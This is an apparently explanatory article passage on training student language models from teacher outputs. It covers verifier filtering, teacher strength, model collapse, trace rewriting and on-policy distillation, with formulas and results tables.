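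A second experiment used a separate teacher, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning. The teacher solved 30 of the 80 tasks, and a student trained on 24 of its accepted plans solved 51. The teacher did worse partly because only 41 of its answers followed the required format, compared with all 80 from the student, which had learned only from well-formed plans.

### More attempts from a cheaper teacher

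Once a verifier removes most bad attempts, a cheap teacher that fails often may be better value than an expensive one. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared the two with equal computing budgets. The cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters $P$, so the same budget buys

$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\, S_{\text{strong}}$$

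attempts per problem, where $S$ is the number of attempts. For Gemma2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that meant three attempts from the smaller model for each one from the larger.

On competition mathematics, at the lower of two budgets, the smaller model's attempts solved 11% more problems than the larger model's and gave 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Students trained on the smaller model's solutions did better at both budgets. Even the larger model, with 27 billion parameters, learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own, with relative gains of 4% to 6%. When both models made the same number of attempts, the larger one was the better teacher, which may explain why developers had preferred strong teachers.

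Whether a weak teacher's extra attempts make up for its lower success rate depends on how much weaker it is. Suppose a strong teacher makes one attempt at a problem and has a 30% chance of solving it, while a weak teacher makes three attempts. If the weak teacher succeeds on 15% of attempts, it has a 39% chance of producing at least one solution. If it succeeds on 5%, the chance is only 14%.

The advantage also depended on the verifier and the subject. When Bansal and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, and either kept every solution or used a language model as the judge, data from the stronger Gemma model was slightly better. Data from Google's cheaper Gemini Flash still beat data from the more expensive Gemini Pro. Results on programming were mixed, and there were only 324 training problems.

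Later test results contradict this. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a model to write proofs that programs are correct. The model solved 39% of tasks within 100 attempts when trained on data from Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 15% when the data came from the lighter o4-mini. The experiment used the same process for both teachers but did not match their costs. *ChartVerse* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about charts, comes closer to a fair comparison. In its tests, 100,000 examples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than 600,000 from a 30-billion-parameter one. Yet filtering and the use of questions with known answers still let an 8-billion-parameter student surpass the smaller teacher that trained it.

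*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) instead favours smaller generators from the student's own model family. Larger models produced more accurate data, but students learned new tasks equally well or better from the smaller generators, which also used 63% to 77% less computation to produce the data. The paper's explanation is that the larger models' output was less like the student's own.

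### When the verifier accepts the wrong thing

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Bansal and colleagues used a problem about the probability that three dice have a product of 180. The only combination is 5, 6 and 6, which occurs in three of the 216 possible rolls, so the answer is 1/72. A model wrote that the dice had to show 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, and listed three orders of those numbers. It also got 3/216, or 1/72, so a check of the final answer accepted its solution.

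Such false positives matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a model is right with probability $\alpha$, and the verifier accepts every right solution but also a fraction $\epsilon$ of the wrong ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the share of accepted solutions that are wrong:

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong solutions ($\epsilon$ = 5%), about 10% of accepted solutions are wrong when the model is right 30% of the time, and 71% are wrong when it is right 2% of the time. More attempts at a hard problem make it more likely that a solution passes the check, but that solution may well be wrong.

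Some faulty reasoning in the training examples may do little harm. Human reviewers found faulty reasoning in 7% more of the smaller Gemma model's accepted mathematics solutions than of the larger model's, but students trained on the smaller model's solutions reasoned no worse. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), researchers removed every example with faulty reasoning by hand. This left fewer examples for training, and the students did 5% to 11% worse than those trained on examples checked only for the right final answer.

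*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found that checking answers was not worthwhile. The researchers generated 63,200 answers with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, applied various filters, and trained students on 31,600 of what remained. Students trained on mathematics data averaged 41.6% across their tests when the answers were chosen at random, 40.0% when another language model had verified them, and 41.9% when all 63,200 were kept. In mathematics, programming and science, no filter clearly beat keeping every answer. Strict test-based checking also added little in training SERA, a family of coding agents.

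These results don't show that the verifier's information is worthless. A strong teacher's unfiltered answers may already be mostly correct, and even its failed trajectories can contain useful steps. Filtering can help more when the teacher is usually wrong, as long as the verifier is accurate.

Test suites check only what their writers thought to test. In an example from *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), two answers to a programming problem passed the same tests. One was 114 tokens long, and the other was 6,945 because the model had followed its solution with unrelated text, including Android code. Random selection among the passing answers put the longer one in the training set. Developers can apply a second criterion to passing answers. For example, *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) selects correct reasoning that the student could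 plausibly have produced itself.

Language models are less reliable verifiers than programs on some tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some model verifiers also accept answers consisting only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Verifiers can also be too strict. In one batch of 222 checking programs that a model wrote for *VerifierBench* (2026), about a third rejected every test case, good or bad. A developer using one of those programs would get no training data for that task, however good the teacher was.

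### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Repeated rounds of filtering and training can make a model's solutions less varied. In theory, filtering leaves the relative probabilities of correct solutions unchanged, but developers collect only a few attempts per task. If the teacher uses a correct approach in 2% of its attempts, a sample of eight attempts will miss it 85% of the time. The student may then rarely use that approach, and it can disappear if the student generates the next training set.

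*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related form of self-distillation, cites an experiment in which pass@1 rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. RLVR can have the same effect. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that standard algorithms raised pass@1, but models given many attempts did worse than they had before training.

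Without a filter, a model that trains repeatedly on its own output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Each round copies the previous model's errors and adds new ones, and rare kinds of output tend to disappear first. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided the training data among groups of models that learned from their collective output. Groups of one or two models did well at first but deteriorated quickly, while a group of 16 started worse but improved over ten rounds.

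Verification can prevent collapse even if it is imperfect. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps right answers with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data when $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues proved that in an idealised problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, a student is always right when $p$ is below this threshold and always wrong when it is above. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. The mathematics verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and 83.8% of right ones would raise it to 71%. Real tasks don't have such a sharp boundary, but the formula shows that a filter's benefit depends on how much likelier the verifier is to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A more capable model isn't necessarily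 better at this. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by Llama-2, a student trained on summaries selected by the stronger Llama-3 did worse than one trained on those Llama-2 selected itself.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds of training on filtered data in linear regression, where the model estimates a set of numbers, $\theta^\star$. Their verifier accepts data that roughly fits its own estimate, $\theta_c$. They proved that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model's estimate converges to $\theta_c$, wherever it started. If $\theta_c$ differs from $\theta^\star$, the model may improve for some rounds and then stop or get worse. Similarly, a model trained for many rounds on calendar fixes tested only in New York could become very good at passing that test without learning to handle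 Tokyo.

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a second network, the verifier, judged most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images degraded severely. The verifier in the best run had itself trained on all 60,000 real images, so it had far more information than the generator started with. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with some of them, image quality stopped improving early or declined.

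## Does a stronger teacher make a better student?

Choosing the teacher with the highest benchmark scores works up to a point, since a model that can't do a task has little to teach about it. But in several recent experiments the strongest model was not the best teacher, even when every training example ended in success. How much a student learns also depends on what the examples show and on what the student can already do.

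### When copying taught only style

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and some announced that they had nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, the models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

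In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT and the imitator were asked how two reinforcement learning algorithms differ. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was entirely wrong, which a reader without expertise could easily miss. Gudibande and colleagues argue that this amount of imitation data, about a thousandth of the text a model is originally trained on, can teach tone and layout but not the underlying knowledge. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. A model trained on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT on that kind of question.

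They concluded that developers should build better base models instead of copying. Base models did improve, but the text available to copy also changed, because some reasoning models let users see their traces. In 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with smaller students, some fine-tuned on about 800,000 selected examples (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). In the OpenThoughts project, Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million traces, raising its average score on 12 tests of mathematics, programming and science from 24.0% to 55.3%. The ChatGPT imitators had made no such gains in accuracy.

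Some of this improvement seems to come from the teacher's reasoning. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected distilled models' answers to new questions, then measured how likely each sentence was under the teacher and under the student before distillation. Many sentences were much more likely under the teacher, so the students had carried its patterns over to problems outside their training data. Many others were about equally likely under both models, and distillation had only made the student produce them more often.

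Style also has a function in a reasoning trace, where words such as "wait" often introduce a check of the previous step. When Guha and colleagues stripped this self-reflection from 12,000 traces, their student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. But the edit shortened the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 330, so it must have removed much of the reasoning too.

### Four teachers, the same tasks

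Comparisons of teachers are often unfair because a stronger model solves harder tasks, so its student trains on different problems. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by giving four teachers the same tasks and the same command-line scaffold. The researchers took questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and had a language model turn each into a task with instructions, files and tests. They kept a task only if its reference solution passed the tests.

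From the tasks that all four had solved, the researchers took 8,100 successful trajectories per teacher and trained two sizes of student, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and averaged three trials:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Turns per trajectory | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
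| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Students of the weakest teacher scored highest, and those taught by the strongest model scored lowest. All the students improved on their starting scores of 2.5% and 3.4%, but they stayed far below their teachers. Even the best student in the paper, trained on 15,300 DeepSeek trajectories, reached only 24.3%.

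DeepSeek's trajectories were the longest, so they might have contained more mistakes and recoveries to learn from. To check this, Yang, Tao and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each. A 32B student trained on the longest successful attempts scored 12.7%, and one trained on the shortest scored 13.9%. They also compared the teachers on 1,700 tasks that all four had solved without any error messages. DeepSeek's 32B student still scored 19.1%, compared with 10.5% for Opus's.

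### Looking before acting

The researchers' explanation is that DeepSeek inspected files before changing them and checked the results afterwards, while Opus often went straight to the solution. On the calendar bug, an expert might guess from the words "west of London" that the program converts midnight from universal time, and edit the right function at once. The fix is correct, but the trajectory doesn't show how to find the function. A student that copies this trajectory may learn to edit files it has never read. A teacher that searches for "all-day", opens the file and runs the function on a test date shows steps that also work on other bugs.

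To measure this, Yang, Tao and colleagues defined the targeted observation ratio (TOR). If $A$ is the set of commands that change something and $O$ the set of commands that only look, then

$$\mathrm{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in A : \text{some } o \in O \text{ came before } a \text{ and looked at a related path}\}|}{|A|}$$

Reading a script before running it counts toward the ratio, unlike reading an unrelated file. The ratio was 2.5% for Opus, 6.5% for Qwen, 7.3% for GLM and 13.4% for DeepSeek. Ranking the teachers by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by their 32B students' scores.

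Four teachers are too few to establish a cause, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They stopped training the student to produce the turns in which DeepSeek only looked at something, but kept those turns and their results as context. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. However, masking these turns also removed about 40% of the turns the student was learning to produce. When the researchers masked equal numbers of turns, the 32B student scored 17.2% with relevant observations masked, 19.7% with irrelevant ones masked and 19.1% with a random selection masked. Differences this small could be due to chance variation between runs.

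More convincing evidence came from telling Opus to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything. Its ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score on the same tasks rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. Opus also solved 95.4% of the training tasks, up from 88.7%. Much of its weakness as a teacher was therefore a habit that a short instruction could change.

A student can also learn good habits from failed attempts. The 32B student scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek never solved the task, about the same as the student trained on 8,100 of Opus's successes. The 32B student evidently learned from the sound steps in those failed attempts. The smaller 8B student reached only 3.5% after training on the same failures, barely above its starting score.

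### Which teacher suits which student?

The same pattern appears in mathematics. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models each write solutions to 5,000 problems, then trained five students on each set. They repeated the process three times and averaged the results. Some of the pairings were:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
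|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 31.2% | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 29.6% | 47.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 22.9% | 40.7% | 66.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 33.0% | 52.0% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 34.2% | 52.0% | 74.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 18.2% | 35.2% | 54.1% |

Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between teacher and student scores is close to zero for the 3B and 7B students and about 0.5 for the 14B student. A strong teacher therefore seems to matter more when the student is capable enough to follow it. The two GPT-OSS teachers had poor results with every student, perhaps because their reasoning is unlike that of the students' model families. No student matched its teacher in any of the 55 combinations.

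Guha and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the larger R1. Students trained on QwQ's solutions to mathematics problems averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for those trained on R1's. The paper describes this as a weaker teacher beating a stronger one, but R1 averaged only 1.1 points more than QwQ on the project's tests (65.3% to 64.2%) and was slightly behind on some of the mathematics. The final model, which learned from QwQ, averaged 55.3%. It clearly beat QwQ on only one test, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, where it scored 72.4% and QwQ scored 69.9%.

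In a narrower experiment, a student did overtake its teacher. The task was to label US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or impossible to classify. The teacher, R1, was right 73.9% of the time. Guha and colleagues had R1 label 2,000 opinions five times each, kept the traces whose label matched the majority, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The student scored 81.9%, up from 27.1% before training. Filtering the traces by experts' labels instead raised its score only slightly, to 82.8%. The comparison doesn't include R1's score with a majority vote over five attempts, so part of the student's lead may come from voting.

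Small students can have trouble with long traces and large teachers. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. In one comparison, a reasoning model wrote long traces and an ordinary model of the same size wrote short ones. In another, the teachers had 72 and 3 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 students, the differences in average score were:

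| Student's parameters | Long traces minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |

The student's knowledge of the subject mattered as well as its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. Mixing long and short traces also helped. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% with one long trace for every four short ones, compared with 43.4% on short traces alone and 40.3% on long traces alone.

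### A formula for the best teacher

Other researchers have tried to predict the best teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the ideal size of its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a more general account. They trained students from scratch to match the teacher's probability for every token, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and measured how well each model then predicted ordinary text. The measure is a loss, so lower is better. They found that the student's loss $L_S$ depends on the teacher only through the teacher's own loss $L_T$:

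$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss it would have reached by training on real text without a teacher. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because the teacher's predictions are harder for the student to mimic. Past some point, the second term rises by more than the first falls, so improving the teacher makes the student worse. This is known as the capacity gap.

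In the formula, the gap depends on what the two models have learned ($L_T$ and $\tilde L_S$), not on size alone. As the student's size or training data grows, the second term shrinks, and an unlimited student matches its teacher's loss exactly, which is again the ceiling on pure imitation. The second term is always positive, so the formula can't describe a student that beats its teacher, although Busbridge and colleagues observed such students in some runs.

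They also found that a student does at least as well without a teacher if it has enough real text and computation. Distillation is more efficient below that point, provided the teacher already exists or has other uses. These results are for general training on text and may not apply to fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

### Correct but too unlikely to learn from

A trace can be correct and still contain steps that a particular student would almost never take. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the trace, whether or not the student could have worked out why that token comes next. Each token adds its surprisal, $-\log p$, to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the student gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.1% adds about ten times as much as one with 50%. If a trace has many of these unlikely steps, the student can lower its loss by memorising them without learning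 anything that helps on the next problem.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students could use correct solutions by revealing the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a solution and having the student finish it. Across 1,000 solutions, the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 91.9% of the time. On the solutions that had given the smallest student the most trouble, the rates were 48.0% and 84.8%, so the larger student could often use correct text that the smallest could not.

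Choosing the traces to which a student assigns the highest probability does not solve the problem, because they may teach it nothing new. Yang, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each of six sets of traces. It scored highest, 52.0%, after training on traces from Qwen3-8B, which had an average surprisal of 0.65. It scored 47.6% with the least surprising set, from Magistral-Small (0.55), and 42.7% with the most surprising, from GPT-OSS-20B (1.36).

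They proposed to look also at a token's rank, which is 1 if it is the student's first choice, 2 if it is the second, and so on. Their measure divides one by the other:

$$\text{rank-surprisal ratio} = \frac{\text{average rank of the tokens}}{\text{average surprisal of the tokens}}$$

A lower ratio is better. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 5%, which is a surprisal of 3.0. If it is the student's second most likely token, the ratio is 0.67. If it is the fifteenth, the ratio is 5. The token is equally surprising in both cases, but in the first it is one of the student's most likely alternatives. Across the five students, the ratio's rank correlation with the results of training averaged 0.86, far higher than the correlation for the teacher's own score. *Beyond the Answer* tested the ratio on questions that require combining facts from several documents. A student scored 56.8%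 with traces chosen by the ratio and 54.6% with traces chosen by likelihood.

Liu and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite. They select examples with many sentences to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student does, and they also report better students. The two findings are compatible if useful traces contain steps the student would rarely generate but can still follow. A similar mismatch can arise when the teacher scores the student's own attempts.

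### Rewriting traces for the student

If a good teacher's traces don't suit the student, a developer can rewrite them. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept the answers of Anthropic's model Fable 5 and replaced only the reasoning. Wang trained one model from the Qwen family to reconstruct Qwen's own reasoning from a question and its answer, and another to distinguish real Qwen reasoning from reconstructions. The first model then wrote new reasoning for 5,000 of Fable's answers from coding sessions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with the new reasoning scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained with Fable's own reasoning.

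The gains of 3.7 and 7.1 points come from one training run per method, and the smaller gain amounts to about six problems. The student that learned from Fable's reasoning was unstable. On HumanEval+ it scored 66.5% partway through training, ten points ahead of the other student, then fell to 33.5% and recovered to 64.6%. On MBPP+, the student with rewritten reasoning led at all five checkpoints, which is better evidence. Wang, who also offers such traces through a data service, suspects that their familiar style made them easier to learn from. But familiarity can't be enough, because a student that learned from the reasoning and answers of Qwen's own largest model scored only 47.0% and 24.6%.

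The method in *Beyond the Answer* starts from the student's own attempts. A second model improves the reasoning in attempts that reached the right answer and uses the correct answer to repair failed ones. The method then keeps the candidate that makes a frozen copy of the student most confident in the correct answer. After training on these reasoning traces, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 58.4% on new questions from the training benchmark, compared with 42.6% after training on its own unedited correct traces and 56.2% after training on answers alone. The advantage over answers alone was much larger on a different benchmark, 68.6% to 47.9%, because training on answers alone had improved the student on the training benchmark but made it worse on the other one.

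It is also possible to train a teacher to explain. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher each problem together with its solution, and rewarded it for explanations that a student could use:

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is high when the student assigns a high probability to the correct solution after being given the explanation. On its own, this term would reward a teacher for just stating the solution. The second term penalises steps that are likely for a teacher given the solution but unlikely for a student given only the problem. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Because the teacher is given the solution, it can explain problems it could not solve itself.

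Cetin and colleagues compared the explanations with edited reasoning traces from much larger models. On two mathematics tests and one of graduate-level science, a 32-billion-parameter student averaged 71.4% after training on 1,000 explanations and 65.6% after training on 1,000 traces. With 17,000 examples, the gap narrowed, with averages of 73.2% and 71.5%. Before training, the student had scored 53.2%, and the model the researchers built the teacher from had scored 39.2%. A small teacher can therefore help a much stronger student if it has the solutions, so the method needs problems that somebody has already solved.

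## What if the teacher scores the student's own attempts?

A student trained on its teacher's trajectories sees only the situations the teacher got into. If the teacher never opens the wrong file while working on the calendar bug, its trajectories do not show how to recover from that mistake. The student will sometimes open the wrong file, and then it has to continue from a situation its training did not cover. In on-policy distillation, the student makes the attempt and the teacher scores it, so the student gets guidance on its own mistakes.

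### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a student goes wrong on only 1% of steps while it is in situations like those in its training data. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it takes one bad step on average in a task of 100 steps. If its first mistake leaves it lost, so that every later step is bad too, the average is 37. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps in this worst case is at most

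$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

because a mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and all the steps after it. When errors are rare, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the damage. For a student that recovers at once, it only doubles.

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published an algorithm called DAgger as a remedy. The student first trains on the teacher's demonstrations and then attempts the task. The teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken. The student trains again with these labels added to its training data, and the cycle repeats. The expected damage then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$, as long as the teacher could still recover from the student's mistakes.

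The quadratic figure is a worst case, and copying can do better. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that the number of demonstrations a student needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. They assumed that the total reward for an attempt is bounded, as with a pass-or-fail score, and that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. A small student of a large teacher usually can't, so it has more to gain from practising on its own mistakes.

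### A score for every token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, applies DAgger's idea to language models and builds on several earlier papers. The student attempts a task in the ordinary way. The teacher then processes the finished attempt and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote, given everything before that token. The score for token $y_t$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

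$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then makes new attempts and the process repeats.

Suppose the student is working on the calendar bug and writes a command that opens the wrong file. If it gave the decisive token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is log(0.02/0.4), or about −3. If the student then writes a sensible search term to which it gave 30% and the teacher gives 60%, the score is about +0.7. The teacher scores both the mistake and the recovery, although it would rarely make that mistake itself.

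Added up over an attempt and averaged over many, these scores equal the negative of the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Fine-tuning on the teacher's text and scoring the student's own attempts minimise the same kind of divergence, but in opposite directions. Fine-tuning averages it over what the teacher writes, which penalises the student for rarely doing something the teacher does. Scoring the student's attempts penalises it for doing something the teacher would rarely do, so a small student can settle on one of the teacher's approaches and ignore the rest.

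Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the cubes melt, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as arithmetic. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the reasoning before it.

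The teacher only has to score the student's text, which takes much less time than writing its own solutions. Training can also use unfinished attempts, since the scores don't depend on how an attempt ends. But like strict distillation, the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get.

### What it costs

Thinking Machines Lab started from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after fine-tuning on 400,000 reasoning traces. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% using about 77,000 problems. Extrapolating from the earlier gains, the company estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million traces to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the computation that fine-tuning would have needed if the traces already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher had to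 generate them.

The developers of the Qwen models had reported a similar reduction in processor time. One of their fine-tuned models scored 55.0% on the same competition. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

A further experiment compares the computation needed to find a good policy with the computation needed to copy it. The company trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Reinforcement learning finds good strategies by trial and error, whereas the distilled student gets a score for every token and needs to learn only the final strategy. The student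 came close to its teacher even when it trained on 5,120 attempts at a single problem.

On-policy distillation can also repair damage from other training. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, the model learned about the company but became worse at following instructions. Mixing in ordinary conversations reduced the harm, and on-policy distillation then repaired most of the rest, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

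| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% conversations | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The final student has far more knowledge of the company than its teacher, but that knowledge came from the documents. The student is still slightly worse than the teacher at the skill the teacher taught.

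### Several specialist teachers

Developers now use the method to combine specialists. They train copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each in a single field such as mathematics or coding, and then train one student on tasks from every field. The specialist in each task's field scores the student's attempt. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) cites technical reports from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Kimi describing this approach. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a student of 250 billion parameters learns from twelve specialists. Extra teachers add almost no computation to the scoring because only one scores each attempt, but the developers had to keep copies of all twelve in slower memory and load each one when needed.

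This arrangement meets the condition for skill selection, in which the expert who is better at a question tends to answer it. A student that matched each specialist in that specialist's field would have a higher average across all fields than any specialist, without beating the best specialist in any one field. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, reports that its student matched or even exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains.

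Reinforcement learning in all the fields at once would be simpler, but the developers of a medical model found it hard to balance them that way, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). Averaging the specialists' weights takes even less compute. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which combines specialists that work with images as well as text, merging the weights closed 67% of the gap between the original model and the teachers before any distillation. The paper also cites a study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation did as well as on-policy distillation. Scoring the student's own attempts may therefore help less when the student and its teachers started as the same model.

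### Why the plain method stops at the teacher

On-policy distillation has the same ceiling as off-policy distillation but reaches it more efficiently. The student's average score over an attempt is minus a KL divergence, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the average can't be higher than zero. It reaches zero when the student matches the teacher ($\pi_\theta = \pi_T$). Every token's score is then log 1 = 0, and training has nothing left to change. This holds however bad the teacher is. If the teacher fixes the calendar bug 30% of the time, so does a student that matches it, and the student's failed attempts get the same score as its successful ones.

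In practice, a student never matches its teacher exactly and can end up slightly better or worse. For the student to exceed the teacher reliably, the developer has to change the training target.

### Extrapolating from the teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found a way to do this without new information about which answers are right. They use a third model, the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the student before training. Plain on-policy distillation maximises the average of $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ leaves the value unchanged but splits it into two parts:

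$$\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta} = \log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

The first part acts as a reward for text that the teacher finds likelier than the reference does. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference. The plain method weights them equally, but a developer can multiply the reward by some other number, $\lambda$. Collecting the terms then gives

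$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_T^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\lambda}}\right]$$

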